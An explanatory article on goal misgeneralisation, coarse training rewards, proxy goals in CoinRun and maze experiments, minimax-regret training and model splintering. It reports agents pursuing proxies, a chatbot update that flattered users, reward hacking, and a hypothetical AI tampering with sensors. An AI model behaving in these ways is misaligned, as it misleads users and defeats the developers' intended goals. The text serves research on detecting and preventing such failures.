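# How agents trained on coarse objectives behave when the full target is specified later

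## Coarse objectives, refined targets and three kinds of hidden information

In machine learning, an agent is a system that takes actions in an environment, such as a character in a game, a robot, or a program that writes code. Developers train an agent by scoring its actions and adjusting the agent to raise the score. The score rarely covers everything the developers care about. For example, a company training a delivery robot might score only whether each parcel reached the right door, so a crushed parcel would get the same score as an intact one.

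A training signal like this is a *coarse objective*, meaning that it gives the same score to situations the full target would score differently. For example, it scores a robot that sets parcels down gently the same as one that throws them at the door. A *refined target* is a fuller statement of what the developers want, supplied or applied after training, that does distinguish those situations. The refinement can be a new instruction, a better-informed judge, a hidden test, or a new environment where fragile parcels start to appear.

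### Policies, rewards and distributions

An agent's *policy* is the rule by which it acts. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines it as a mapping from states to actions, so the delivery robot's policy would take a camera image and a map as input and output a movement. A *reward* is a number that measures how desirable an action or a state is. In *reinforcement learning*, an algorithm lets the agent act, adds up the rewards that follow, and changes the policy so that actions that led to high totals become more likely. The total usually discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward two steps away is multiplied by 0.81.

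The *training distribution* is the mix of situations the agent meets in training, including how often it meets each one. A *distribution shift* is a difference between that mix and the mix it meets later. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that answers questions about weather reports. The temperatures in its training reports average 10°C, but it later receives reports from hotter countries, where the average is 20°C.

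Nobody has a formula for a good chatbot answer, so developers often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect raters' preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's scores for the first model's answers. The reward model therefore stands in for the raters, who themselves stand in for the eventual users.

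### Scores as groupings

Any scoring rule sorts outcomes into groups, one for each score. Suppose we describe a delivery by whether the parcel is at the right door, whether it is intact, and whether it is dry, which gives eight possible outcomes. A rule that gives 1 for the right door and 0 for any other door sorts them into two groups of four. A fuller rule gives 1 for an intact, dry parcel at the right door, one half for a damaged or wet parcel at the right door, and 0 for the wrong door. It splits the right-door group into one outcome and three, and leaves the wrong-door group whole. The second grouping is *finer* than the first because each of its groups lies inside a single group of the first. The coarse reward gives an agent no reason to prefer one outcome to another in the same group, so any such preference must come from somewhere else.

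Only the scores that the agent actually receives count here. A developer may have the full target in mind, or even in code, but if training never reaches an outcome, the agent gets no score for it. Many different targets can then fit the training data, as a simpler version of the example shows. Suppose each of the eight outcomes is either good or bad, and training contains only two of them: an intact, dry parcel at the right door, which the developer labels good, and a damaged, wet parcel at the wrong door, which the developer labels bad. The other six outcomes have no label. Each could be good or bad independently of the others, so 2^6 = 64 complete targets fit the training data equally well.

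Before any labels there were 2^8 = 256 candidate targets, and each label halves the number. In the machine learning lecture *Is Learning Feasible?*, Chan (2020) does the same count with six of the eight inputs labelled, which leaves four targets. Chan points out that as long as every target remains allowed, a learner can do no better than guess at random on the two unseen inputs.

Real learners favour some candidates over others, because the design of a neural network and of its training algorithm makes some rules easier to learn. Researchers call this *inductive bias*. It narrows the choice but can still leave several candidates. Suppose the robot's learning algorithm considers only rules that depend on a single feature. Three such rules fit both labels: a delivery is good if the parcel is at the right door, if it is intact, or if it is dry. At least two of these rules disagree on each of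 the six unlabelled outcomes. The bias has cut 64 candidates to three, but the developer has not chosen which of the three the robot learns.

In a *distinguishing situation*, two goals that both fit the training signal call for different actions. Suppose the robot is at the wrong door with a dry parcel, and it is about to rain. It should carry on if its goal is to reach the right door, but put the parcel down if its goal is to keep the parcel dry. A *proxy goal* earns high reward in training but differs from the intended goal elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. "Go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese", and the two goals call for different actions only when the cheese is somewhere else.

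### Hidden from whom

Information that matters to the refined target can be missing in three ways, and it helps to specify who lacks it and why in each case.

Sometimes training never includes a case that distinguishes between two possible targets. A trainee waiter who has only served tables where the oldest guest asked for the bill cannot tell whether to give it to the oldest guest or to whoever asks, and serving more tables like these will not help.

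In other cases the agent encounters the information but is never rewarded for using it. A commuter may walk past the same pharmacy every morning for years without learning its closing time, because she has no use for it until the evening she needs medicine. Whether an agent retains anything from such experience depends on how it learns.

In the third case, the agent has information that its evaluator lacks. A mechanic knows whether he replaced the oil filter, but the customer sees only an invoice and a car that starts.

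The first two kinds are not sharply separated. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent in a small grid world to collect apples while monsters chased it. The agent could also pick up shields, which gave no reward but protected it from the monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present for that long, so a policy that prioritized shields did well. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Training contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart, since apples brought reward and shields never did, but an agent could largely ignore the difference and still score well. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

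Friedl and colleagues call a variable *latent* for a party that does not directly observe it, so the same fact can be latent for one party and observed by another. For example, Neptune was latent for the astronomers who had inferred its position from the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846. During training, developers cannot give direct feedback on anything that is latent for them. If the weather reports contain no measurement of sunshine, nobody can check an answer about sunshine against the truth.

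Equal access to data does not remove the problem. In another of their examples, a drone streams its laser scanner readings to a human operator. The drone can work out the shape and distance of the objects around it from these readings, but the operator cannot interpret them.

### A wrong reward, a wrong goal and a lost skill

An agent that did well in training can disappoint its developers later for different reasons. One is that the reward may have been wrong from the start, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls goal misspecification. The report cites an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers grew more persuasive to the people who judged them, but no better at getting the answers right. Lambert's example is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model flattered its users extremely. When one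 user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model called this "incredibly powerful". Lambert suggests that preference data can reinforce such behaviour if it puts too much weight on being supportive and too little on being accurate. If so, "the metric itself was never quite right", in Lambert's words, and the problem arose without any distribution shift because the model had become better at what the score measured.

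*Goal misgeneralisation* can happen even when the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies the term to an agent that keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. For example, game agents ran to the end of a level instead of collecting the coin. In a *capability failure*, the agent does badly in new situations because its skills break down, whatever its goal.

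Shah and colleagues produced both failures in a single agent. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode, earning a positive reward for each correct visit and a negative one for each mistake. In training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it, which worked as well as learning the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent still steered skilfully past every obstacle, but it kept following the bot and incurring penalties, even though it could observe them.

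The second failure reduced the reward far more. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have ended with a reward of 0 or 1, while the one that followed the bad guide ended well below zero. This is the main practical reason to distinguish the two failures. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that the usual remedy for the first may make the second worse. A better internal model of the world would probably reduce capability failures, but an agent with a wrong goal could use the same model to pursue that goal more effectively.

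Shah and colleagues use "goal" to mean a task the agent performs well in a given setting, whether or not anything inside the agent represents it. They also require that the agent could have done the intended task in the new setting. Their provisional test is whether a little further tuning would bring out the skill. Without this requirement, an agent that had merely lost the ability to find the spheres might be counted as pursuing a different goal.

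One way to classify a failure is to apply the reward rule from training to the bad behaviour. If the behaviour would score well, the reward was wrong. If it would score badly, the next check is whether the agent still has the skill that the intended task needs. The method fails when the rule doesn't give a reliable score in the new situation, which may be common. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in distinguishing situations, but concede that in practice it may be wrong there.

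### What a training score leaves out

All of these agents can have the same score at the end of training. Shah and colleagues point out that two settings of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, can both perform well on the training data but behave differently on later data. Which one a developer gets depends on inductive bias and on chance, such as the random numbers training starts from. Testing on data held back from training doesn't help if that data comes from the same source. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found predictors that performed equally well on held-out data but behaved very differently in use, in areas including medical imaging and predicting clinical risk from health records.

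Including a few training situations that distinguish the proxy goal from the true goal may not be enough either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this for agents whose total reward, or return, lies between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of training mazes in which the two goals call for different behavior. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses reward only in those mazes, and at most 1 in each, so its average return is within α of the best possible. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, then it can stop at the proxy policy. Suppose that one training maze in a thousand has its cheese away from the corner, and that the developer accepts any policy within 0.01 of the best score. If nine mazes in ten are of this kind after deployment, and pursuing the proxy can lose more than half of the possible return in each, then a policy the developer accepted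 can lose more than 0.45 on average. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not how often training will find it.

With a wrong reward the difficulty is more basic, because the score itself is in doubt. The developer would expect a high score both from an agent that does the task and from one that exploits a flaw in the scoring. Later behaviour alone does not always reveal the cause. The essay *confusion around the term reward hacking* observes that a model may cheat on a task because a faulty reward reinforced cheating, or because a sound reward taught it a persistence that carried over badly. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what the model was rewarded for in training.

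The first cases, mostly from games and mazes, involve distinctions that were absent from the agent's training or never affected its reward. The next involve evaluators who know less than the agent they score, and the last involve coding agents that could see only some of the tests they faced.

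## Game agents that ran to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test how well agents perform on levels they weren't trained on. The character starts at the far left of the level, and the only coin is at the far right. Between them are obstacles, some of them moving, that kill the character on contact. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. A level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. A program builds each level from a number called a seed, so researchers can generate as many levels as they need.

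The levels differ widely in layout and difficulty, but the coin is always at the right-hand end. An agent that goes for the coin therefore earns the same reward as one that heads for the end of the level.

### The moved coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues used this overlap in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, with a reward of 10 for the coin. They then tested them on levels where the coin lay at a random reachable spot. The agents still avoided enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this experiment as its example of goal misgeneralisation.

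Because an agent that only runs right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would collect a coin it could not see. Agents trained only on end-of-level coins missed a visible coin less often than this baseline, so seeing the coin may have influenced them somewhat. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found almost no difference in reward between visible and invisible coins. The different algorithm might explain why the results differed. In both experiments the agents usually ran past the coin.

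Langosco and colleagues then varied the share of training levels in which the coin lay at a random spot. When the share was just 2%, agents ran past the coin far less often, and larger shares reduced the failure further. Shah and colleagues instead placed the coin at random within the last 20% of every training level. The resulting agents collected coins anywhere in a level, including in parts where none had appeared during training.

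Other games may need much more variety in training. In one of Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained more agents with the cheese placed at random within increasingly large regions around the corner. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the corner itself was usually empty by then.

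### What the agent was running towards

An agent that runs to the end of each level might be trying to move right or to reach the wall that closes off the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the character pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "reach the wall".

The agent's estimates of future reward suggest a different goal. Its network has two outputs, an actor that selects the next action and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The training algorithm uses the critic's estimates to adjust the actor. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had always been in training. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the estimate. The actor and critic had learned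 different proxies for the coin.

Judging from behaviour whether an agent has a goal at all also takes some care. Langosco and colleagues propose comparing two explanations of an agent's path, one in which the agent is heading for a particular place and one in which it follows a fixed rule that turns whatever is in front of it into a move. They tried the comparison on paths they had constructed in a small grid world. The probability that the agent was pursuing a goal was 0.9999 for paths that led reliably to the goal's former location, and 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting point. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so what we know about the CoinRun agents' goals comes from less formal tests like the one with the wall.

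### Surplus keys and a bad guide

In CoinRun, the proxy matched the intended goal perfectly during training. Langosco and colleagues also built a maze game in which the match was looser. The agent collects keys and uses them to open chests. Each chest uses up one key, and the agent earns a reward only for opening chests. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so looking for every key helped the agent earn rewards. In the test mazes, which held twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to pick up all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner.

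Collecting a useless key delays the agent, and discounting makes later chests worth less. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.999, a chest opened 40 steps late is worth 0.999^40, or about 96%, of what it would have been worth on time. The loss is small unless the agent never reaches the chest, so even a few training mazes with surplus keys might have done little to change its behavior.

Researchers designed the CoinRun and key-maze experiments to produce this kind of failure. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) explain that the behaviour of the agent that followed its partner to coloured spheres in the wrong order came out of earlier work on agents that learn from others, and that they did not design it. In the earlier work, the partner sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, and the agent learned to remember the order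 and carry on alone. Its developers never rewarded it for following, but they did train it to predict where the partner was relative to itself, which may have made following easier to learn.

The agent never trained with a partner that was wrong. But unlike the agent in CoinRun, it could observe the penalties for its mistake, so it could have stopped following the partner after the first wrong sphere and started exploring. Presumably it kept following because a penalty in training had never meant that the partner was unreliable.

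### Why an agent learns the proxy

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. First, training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work in a new setting. An agent that has only memorised a sequence of moves will fail there, which is a capability failure. Second, there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal during training but not afterwards. Both conditions are easy to meet, since almost every real task requires varied training and complex environments contain many proxies.

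The two conditions make the failure possible, but they don't determine which goal the agent learns. Friedl and colleagues prove a general result, but it too shows only that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it is easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy may be easier because it depends on simpler features, or on features that the network picks up more readily. "Move right", for example, doesn't require the agent to recognise a coin. A proxy may also be denser, meaning that the agent achieves it more often and so gets more frequent feedback. For example, an agent usually picks up a key before it opens a chest.

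Langosco and colleagues draw an analogy to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants. Yet people mostly care about things like food and love, which used to go along with having descendants and are much easier to pursue. They also cite earlier work showing that an agent with limited experience or computing power can earn more of the true reward if it trains on a proxy. If so, a proxy can be useful to a learner until the environment changes.

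In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in training favoured colour over shape. This shows that inductive bias can determine which feature an agent pursues when training doesn't, but not why one feature is easier to learn than another.

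Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested that more directly. They trained agents to steer a mouse to cheese in mazes where the cheese usually lay on a dish. The agents see the maze as a stack of grids, one of which marks the cheese. The researchers varied how many identical grids marked the dish. With one dish grid, agents were fairly likely to learn to go for the cheese even when very few training mazes separated it from the dish. Extra dish grids made agents trained in the ordinary way much more likely to go for the dish. The reward and the mazes were the same throughout, so the extra grids must have caused the change.

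### Average reward and worst-case regret

In CoinRun, including some training levels with the coin away from the end of the level helped, but a developer who doesn't know what proxy to expect may not know which levels to add. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a training method that searches for such levels automatically.

In the formal setting, a *level* θ specifies everything that can vary, such as the walls, the starting position and the position of the cheese. The agent sees the level, and its policy π earns an expected discounted return V(π; θ) under the true goal. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible true return. The share of C-distinguishing levels is α in training and rises to β after deployment,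 and all other levels are non-distinguishing.

Standard training aims for the highest average return on the training levels. By Theorem 1 in the previous section, a policy within ε of the best training average can pursue the proxy everywhere if α is no larger than ε. After deployment, its average true return can be more than βC below the best possible.

The alternative is to look at *regret*, which is the gap between the best return any policy could earn in a level and the return the agent's policy earns:

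G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

If the shortest path to the cheese takes 10 moves and the discount factor is 0.999, the best possible return is 0.999^9, or about 0.991. A mouse that goes to an empty corner and stays there earns 0, so its regret is about 0.991. If walls seal off the cheese, no policy can earn anything, so the same mouse has a regret of 0.

In the earlier case, one training level in 1,000 distinguishes the proxy from the true goal. If pursuing the proxy loses a full point of reward on that level and nothing elsewhere, the average loss is only 0.001, which has little effect on training for average reward. But the policy's worst-case regret, the most it loses on any level, is 1. An adversary that selects training levels for high regret would therefore select that level repeatedly. If the level came to make up half of training, the average loss would rise to 0.5,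 enough to affect training strongly.

*Minimax regret* means choosing the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues let an adversary choose any mix of levels. Under their Theorem 2, a policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best possible return on any mix of levels it meets after deployment.

The agent can see which level it is in, so some policy acts optimally in every level and has a worst-case regret of 0. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including the mix after deployment. In the example, an ε of 0.01 would rule out the proxy policy, since its regret is 1. The converse also holds, so a developer who wants a guarantee against every possible shift between these levels has to find such a policy. If the adversary is imperfect and can miss the largest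 regret by up to η, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training on the levels where the agent earned the least reward, rather than those with the most regret. The adversary filled its collection with mazes in which the mouse could not reach the cheese. For most training mixes, about 80% of the collection was unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the ordinary mazes it drew from. The agents did badly even in ordinary mazes. An adversary that selects for high regret does not favor unsolvable mazes, because their regret is always 0.

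The guarantee is weaker when the agent cannot see the whole level. Suppose the cheese is behind one of two identical doors and the agent can open only one. Whatever it does, it will lose half a point on average across the two levels, so its worst-case regret can't fall below 0.5. Reducing a regret of 0.4 on some other level then doesn't improve the minimax objective. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes how, in practice, the adversary keeps selecting levels where the agent can't improve once it has reached the lowest achievable bound on all levels.

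### Results in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three 13-by-13 grid games modelled on the earlier experiments. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They then tested the agents on levels from the distinguishing generator.

The baseline was *domain randomisation*, which draws training levels from a fixed mix. The table gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels it needed.

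| Game | Ordinary training level | Distinguishing level | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere in the maze | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

Agents trained with smaller shares than these still did well on ordinary levels, but on distinguishing levels they successfully pursued the proxy. So the 2% that worked well in CoinRun would not have been enough in two of the three games.

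Longer training helped a little. In the dish game, when one level in 1,000 was a distinguishing level, agents trained past the usual 200 million steps gradually stopped going for the dish. When distinguishing levels were rarer, 1.5 billion steps of domain randomisation did not match 200 million steps of most of the regret-based methods.

The researchers compared two regret-based methods. *Prioritised level replay* keeps a collection of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them. *ACCEL* does the same, but also makes small changes to the levels, such as moving a wall or the starting position, and keeps the altered versions if their estimated regret is high.

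Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return in each level. A practical estimate is the highest return the agent has earned there so far. The researchers also wrote a program that solved each maze exactly, to test the effect of a better estimate.

In most cases the adversary selected distinguishing levels much more often than chance, and this was usually enough to correct the agent's goal. In the corner game, every regret-based method succeeded when 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing, while domain randomisation needed 10%. ACCEL with exact regret did best, performing well in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. The extra search roughly doubled training time in the two cheese games, from about 40 to 80 minutes per run.

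Prioritised replay with the practical estimate was the least robust of the regret-based methods. Replay can only keep levels the generator has already produced. If one level in 100,000 is distinguishing, a random batch of 4,096 levels has about a 4% chance of containing one.

In the keys-and-chests game, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomisation. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so an agent is unlikely to earn a high return there by chance. Suppose the best possible return in a level is 2.9, but the agent has never earned more than 1.5 and now averages 1.4. Its true regret is 1.5, but the estimate is only 0.1 because it uses the agent's own best return, so the adversary passes over the level that the agent most needs to train on. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that ACCEL's flexibility made things worse by letting the adversary follow the faulty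 estimates further.

Errors in estimating regret are a general weakness of current methods. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) calls them a fundamental challenge and adds that they can also draw training towards levels where the agent does badly only because of randomness. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) works on better estimates. It also restates the theoretical result that the agent can solve every solvable level if training reaches an equilibrium between the agent and the adversary. Some of the trained maze agents did not achieve this. When the researchers moved the cheese around a single maze, these agents failed to collect it when it was on certain squares.

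### Levels the generator cannot produce

The adversary can only select levels it can produce, however good the regret estimate is. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so when the underlying mix contained no distinguishing levels, the agents learned the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then allowed edits that could move the cheese anywhere or change the numbers of keys and chests. With these edits, ACCEL prevented the failure even when the original mix contained no distinguishing levels.

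This method has an advantage over adding levels by hand because developers do not have to guess the proxy. However, they need a generator that can vary the right thing and a reward that remains correct when it does. If a CoinRun generator always put the coin at the end, the method would fail, because an agent that skilfully runs right has almost no regret on any level the generator can build. Similarly, a generator for the sphere task could rearrange the obstacles endlessly without producing a partner that takes the wrong route. The sphere-following agent's developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners, but that requires someone to think of varying the partner.

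According to Shah and colleagues, the main difficulty with adding variety to training is that designers must foresee which variations matter. They imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. It might have learned to book restaurants instead of arranging whatever kind of meeting she preferred, and nobody would have noticed until she asked for a video call. Designers could have included a pandemic in a simulator, but they would have had to realize that it mattered. Many other conditions stay constant throughout training, such as the absence of a major world war.

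If no available level distinguishes the goals, the choice between them has to depend on something other than the reward. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues solved a simplified version of the moved-coin problem with an algorithm that keeps several hypotheses about the reward.

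## Rewards whose concepts split when the model of the world becomes finer

Before the 20th century, doctors could treat a stopped heart as death. Someone whose heart had stopped also became permanently unresponsive, and their brain began to decay, so it hardly mattered which of these signs defined death. Surgeons can now stop a patient's heart and have the patient walking the next day. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical police AI that learned the old definition and arrested heart transplant surgeons because it counted their patients as killed. Brain death has largely replaced the old definition, but a technology that could rebuild brains would force another change.

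Stuart Armstrong, who led the CoinRun work on keeping several hypotheses about the reward, calls this *model splintering*. A model here describes the world in terms of certain features. It splinters when features that used to occur together no longer do, so that concepts built on them no longer clearly apply. A reward that uses one of those concepts then no longer determines what the agent should do. Franklin and colleagues argue that every concept outside mathematics is a collection of correlated features, which would leave almost any reward open to this problem.

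### A finer model of a gas

Physicists have often replaced one imperfect model with another. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas, and treats all gases alike. For one mole of gas in a one-litre flask at 300 kelvin, it gives a pressure of about 24.9 bar. The van der Waals equation also accounts for how much space the molecules fill and how strongly they attract each other. For the same flask, it gives about 24.6 bar if the gas is nitrogen and 22.4 bar if it is carbon dioxide. A mole of gas in this flask is therefore a single situation in the coarse model but several situations in the finer one.

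Some rewards still apply unchanged when the model becomes finer. A controller rewarded for keeping the pressure below 23 bar can keep the same reward, because pressure means the same thing in the coarse and finer models.

Armstrong's *Technical model refinement formalism* defines a model M as a set of features F, a set of environments E and a probability distribution Q.

A *feature* has a label and a set of values it can take, such as red and blue for colour. It may have several values at once, or none. White light, for example, has many frequencies and no height. The labels have no meaning of their own. Temperature and frequency both range over the positive numbers, and only their relations to other features distinguish them.

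A *world* assigns true or false to every value of every feature. If the features are colour (red or blue) and shape (cube or egg), there are four values and therefore 2^4 = 16 worlds, including some in which an object is both red and blue or has no shape. The *environments* are the worlds to which the model applies. If every object must have exactly one colour and one shape, four environments remain. For Newtonian mechanics, the environments would exclude worlds where objects move at close to the speed of light.

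Q gives the probability of some environments given others. In the ideal gas model, it gives the temperature from the pressure, volume and amount of gas.

A second model M* *refines* M if it covers at least the same ground and predicts at least as well. To compare the two, we need a map q from some of the finer environments, E*₀, to the coarse ones, and every coarse environment must have at least one finer environment that maps to it. For the gas, q simply forgets which gas is in the flask. The finer model's predictions translate back into coarse terms like this:

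Q*₀(E₁ | E₂) = Q*(q⁻¹(E₁) | q⁻¹(E₂))

Here q⁻¹(E₁) is the set of finer environments that q maps into E₁. M* is a refinement if Q*₀ is at least as good as Q, where "good" means some mix of accuracy and simplicity that the formalism does not specify.

The definition covers several kinds of change. A model can predict better with the same features, or it can gain features, as when physicists added electromagnetism to Newtonian mechanics. It can also keep its features and extend to more environments, as when an agent trained on CoinRun is tested on levels where the coin has moved.

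### Sorting bleggs and rubes

For rewards, Armstrong borrows an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. A factory handles two kinds of object. Bleggs are blue, furry and egg-shaped, glow in the dark, and contain vanadium. Rubes are red, smooth and cube-shaped, don't glow, and contain palladium.

Suppose a robot learns to put rubes in a bin, and its trainer looks only at colour. The robot earns 1 for putting a red object in the bin and 0 for a blue one, so R(red) = 1 and R(blue) = 0. All the training objects are red cubes or blue eggs. The robot then gets a finer model that includes shape, and moves to a factory that also produces red eggs and blue cubes.

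The map q covers only the objects that correspond to training, so it sends red cubes to "red" and blue eggs to "blue". A *refactoring* of R is a reward R* on the finer model that agrees with R wherever q applies:

R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every e* in E*₀

This requires R*(red cube) = 1 and R*(blue egg) = 0, but puts no condition on the other two objects. The table shows three rewards that satisfy it.

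| Object put in the bin | Reward for colour | Reward for shape | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue egg | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red egg | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blue cube | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

If the new factory produced only red cubes and blue eggs, the three rewards would always agree, and adding shape to the model would do no harm. The rewards disagree about red eggs and blue cubes, which training never included. Armstrong says a refinement *splinters* a reward when the reward has no unique natural refactoring. "Natural" here means roughly that the new reward is simple to state in the new features.

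The outcome can depend on the order in which the robot meets new objects and learns new features. Suppose the robot meets red eggs while its model still contains only colour. The reward extends to them naturally, as a reward for red things, and it keeps that meaning when the robot later learns about shape. A robot that goes straight from training to the model with both features finds that shape fits the training rewards as well as colour does. Armstrong therefore wants an AI to check for splintering against its original training environment each time, rather than against its latest version of the reward.

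Armstrong's proposal depends heavily on which rewards count as "natural". A reward for every red object except one particular rube that arrives next Tuesday also fits the training data. If that counted as natural, every new object would split the reward. But an odd exception is sometimes right. One reader of the proposal imagined a factory manager who keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. The sorting robot should leave them there, even though this means making an exception for two particular objects.

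The formalism has other gaps. Armstrong has also stated it in category theory, the mathematics of structures and the transformations between them. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models*, by a category theorist, finds that it doesn't settle which transformations between models should count, so there is little yet to prove theorems about. Armstrong lists some of the same weaknesses, including that it doesn't incorporate improvements to Q. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he says he is unsure whether the formalism is useful except as a thinking tool.

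### Why study the step between two imperfect models

Many proposals for safe AI start from an ideal and then approximate it. One such ideal is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible program as an explanation of what it observes. Armstrong thinks researchers should pay more attention to the step from one imperfect model to the next.

One of Armstrong's reasons is that human values have no ideal version to approximate, since nobody has a complete moral theory that a programmer could implement. People start with rules of thumb and extend them when new cases come up. His example in the interview is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The people who wrote the phrase did not intend that result, but it is a recognisable extension of what they wrote.

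Another reason is that an ideal agent such as AIXI might not notice anything unusual. When quantum mechanics replaces classical mechanics as its best model of physics, AIXI shifts probability from some programs to others, as it does after any observation. Nothing in its algorithm indicates that the concepts in its reward may no longer apply. An agent that compares its old and new models has a reason at that point to become cautious or ask for help.

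The step may also be an easier problem. If workers remove unusual objects before they reach the sorting robot, the robot needs only a way to handle the few ambiguous objects that the workers miss, rather than a complete theory of what a rube is.

Someone who prefers the ideal could reply that a large enough set of hypotheses would have included the missing feature from the start. Armstrong accepts that one can always describe the change this way afterwards. But the robot's designers did not know about the feature beforehand, and they have to decide what to do when it turns up.

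The effect of order in the factory example is a problem for Armstrong's approach, though. Each step can look natural, yet several together can produce a reward that nobody would have chosen from the original examples. Returning to the training data at each step guards against this, but only as long as the training examples can still be interpreted in the new model.

### Unfamiliar surroundings or a changed model

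One reader commenting on Armstrong's proposal objected that it conflated encountering an unfamiliar distribution with splintering, which happens when a learning system revises its own model. Suppose a classifier is trained to tell cats from dogs using only black cats and white dogs, so it learns to go by colour. If it is then shown white cats, it is outside its training distribution, but it hasn't revised its model, and its features and probabilities are the same as before.

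Armstrong asked why the difference mattered, since methods for one case might work for the other. The reader answered that it matters for prevention, because developers can guard against unfamiliar surroundings by controlling the environment or detecting when it changes, but to guard against a harmful revision they have to change the learning system. The reader agreed that once something had gone wrong, the remedies might be much the same, such as switching the agent off. Armstrong replied that he was most interested in remedies an agent could apply itself.

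Armstrong's definition covers the cat classifier because it treats extensions to new environments as refinements, even if no feature changes. But the standard CoinRun agent got no warning, because moving the coin changed nothing in its network and it had no procedure for checking whether its old rewards still had a single meaning. Developers have to add the comparison of models to an agent like that.

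The same reader suggested defining rewards only in terms of features that every later model will keep, such as the readings of particular sensors. This prevents one kind of splintering because the meaning of the readings stays fixed. But the AI could improve the readings by interfering with the sensors, as in the case Franklin and colleagues describe of an AI that must reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide as measured by a network of sensors.

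### Several rewards from the same labels

*Concept extrapolation* is Armstrong's name for extending a concept across a splintering. The method generates candidate extensions and then chooses among them, whereas ordinary training produces only one candidate. Franklin and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on pictures of wolves on snow and foxes on grass. It may learn to separate white from green, and then fail when the animals appear in other habitats. Concept extrapolation would aim to produce both an animal classifier and a background classifier from the same pictures.

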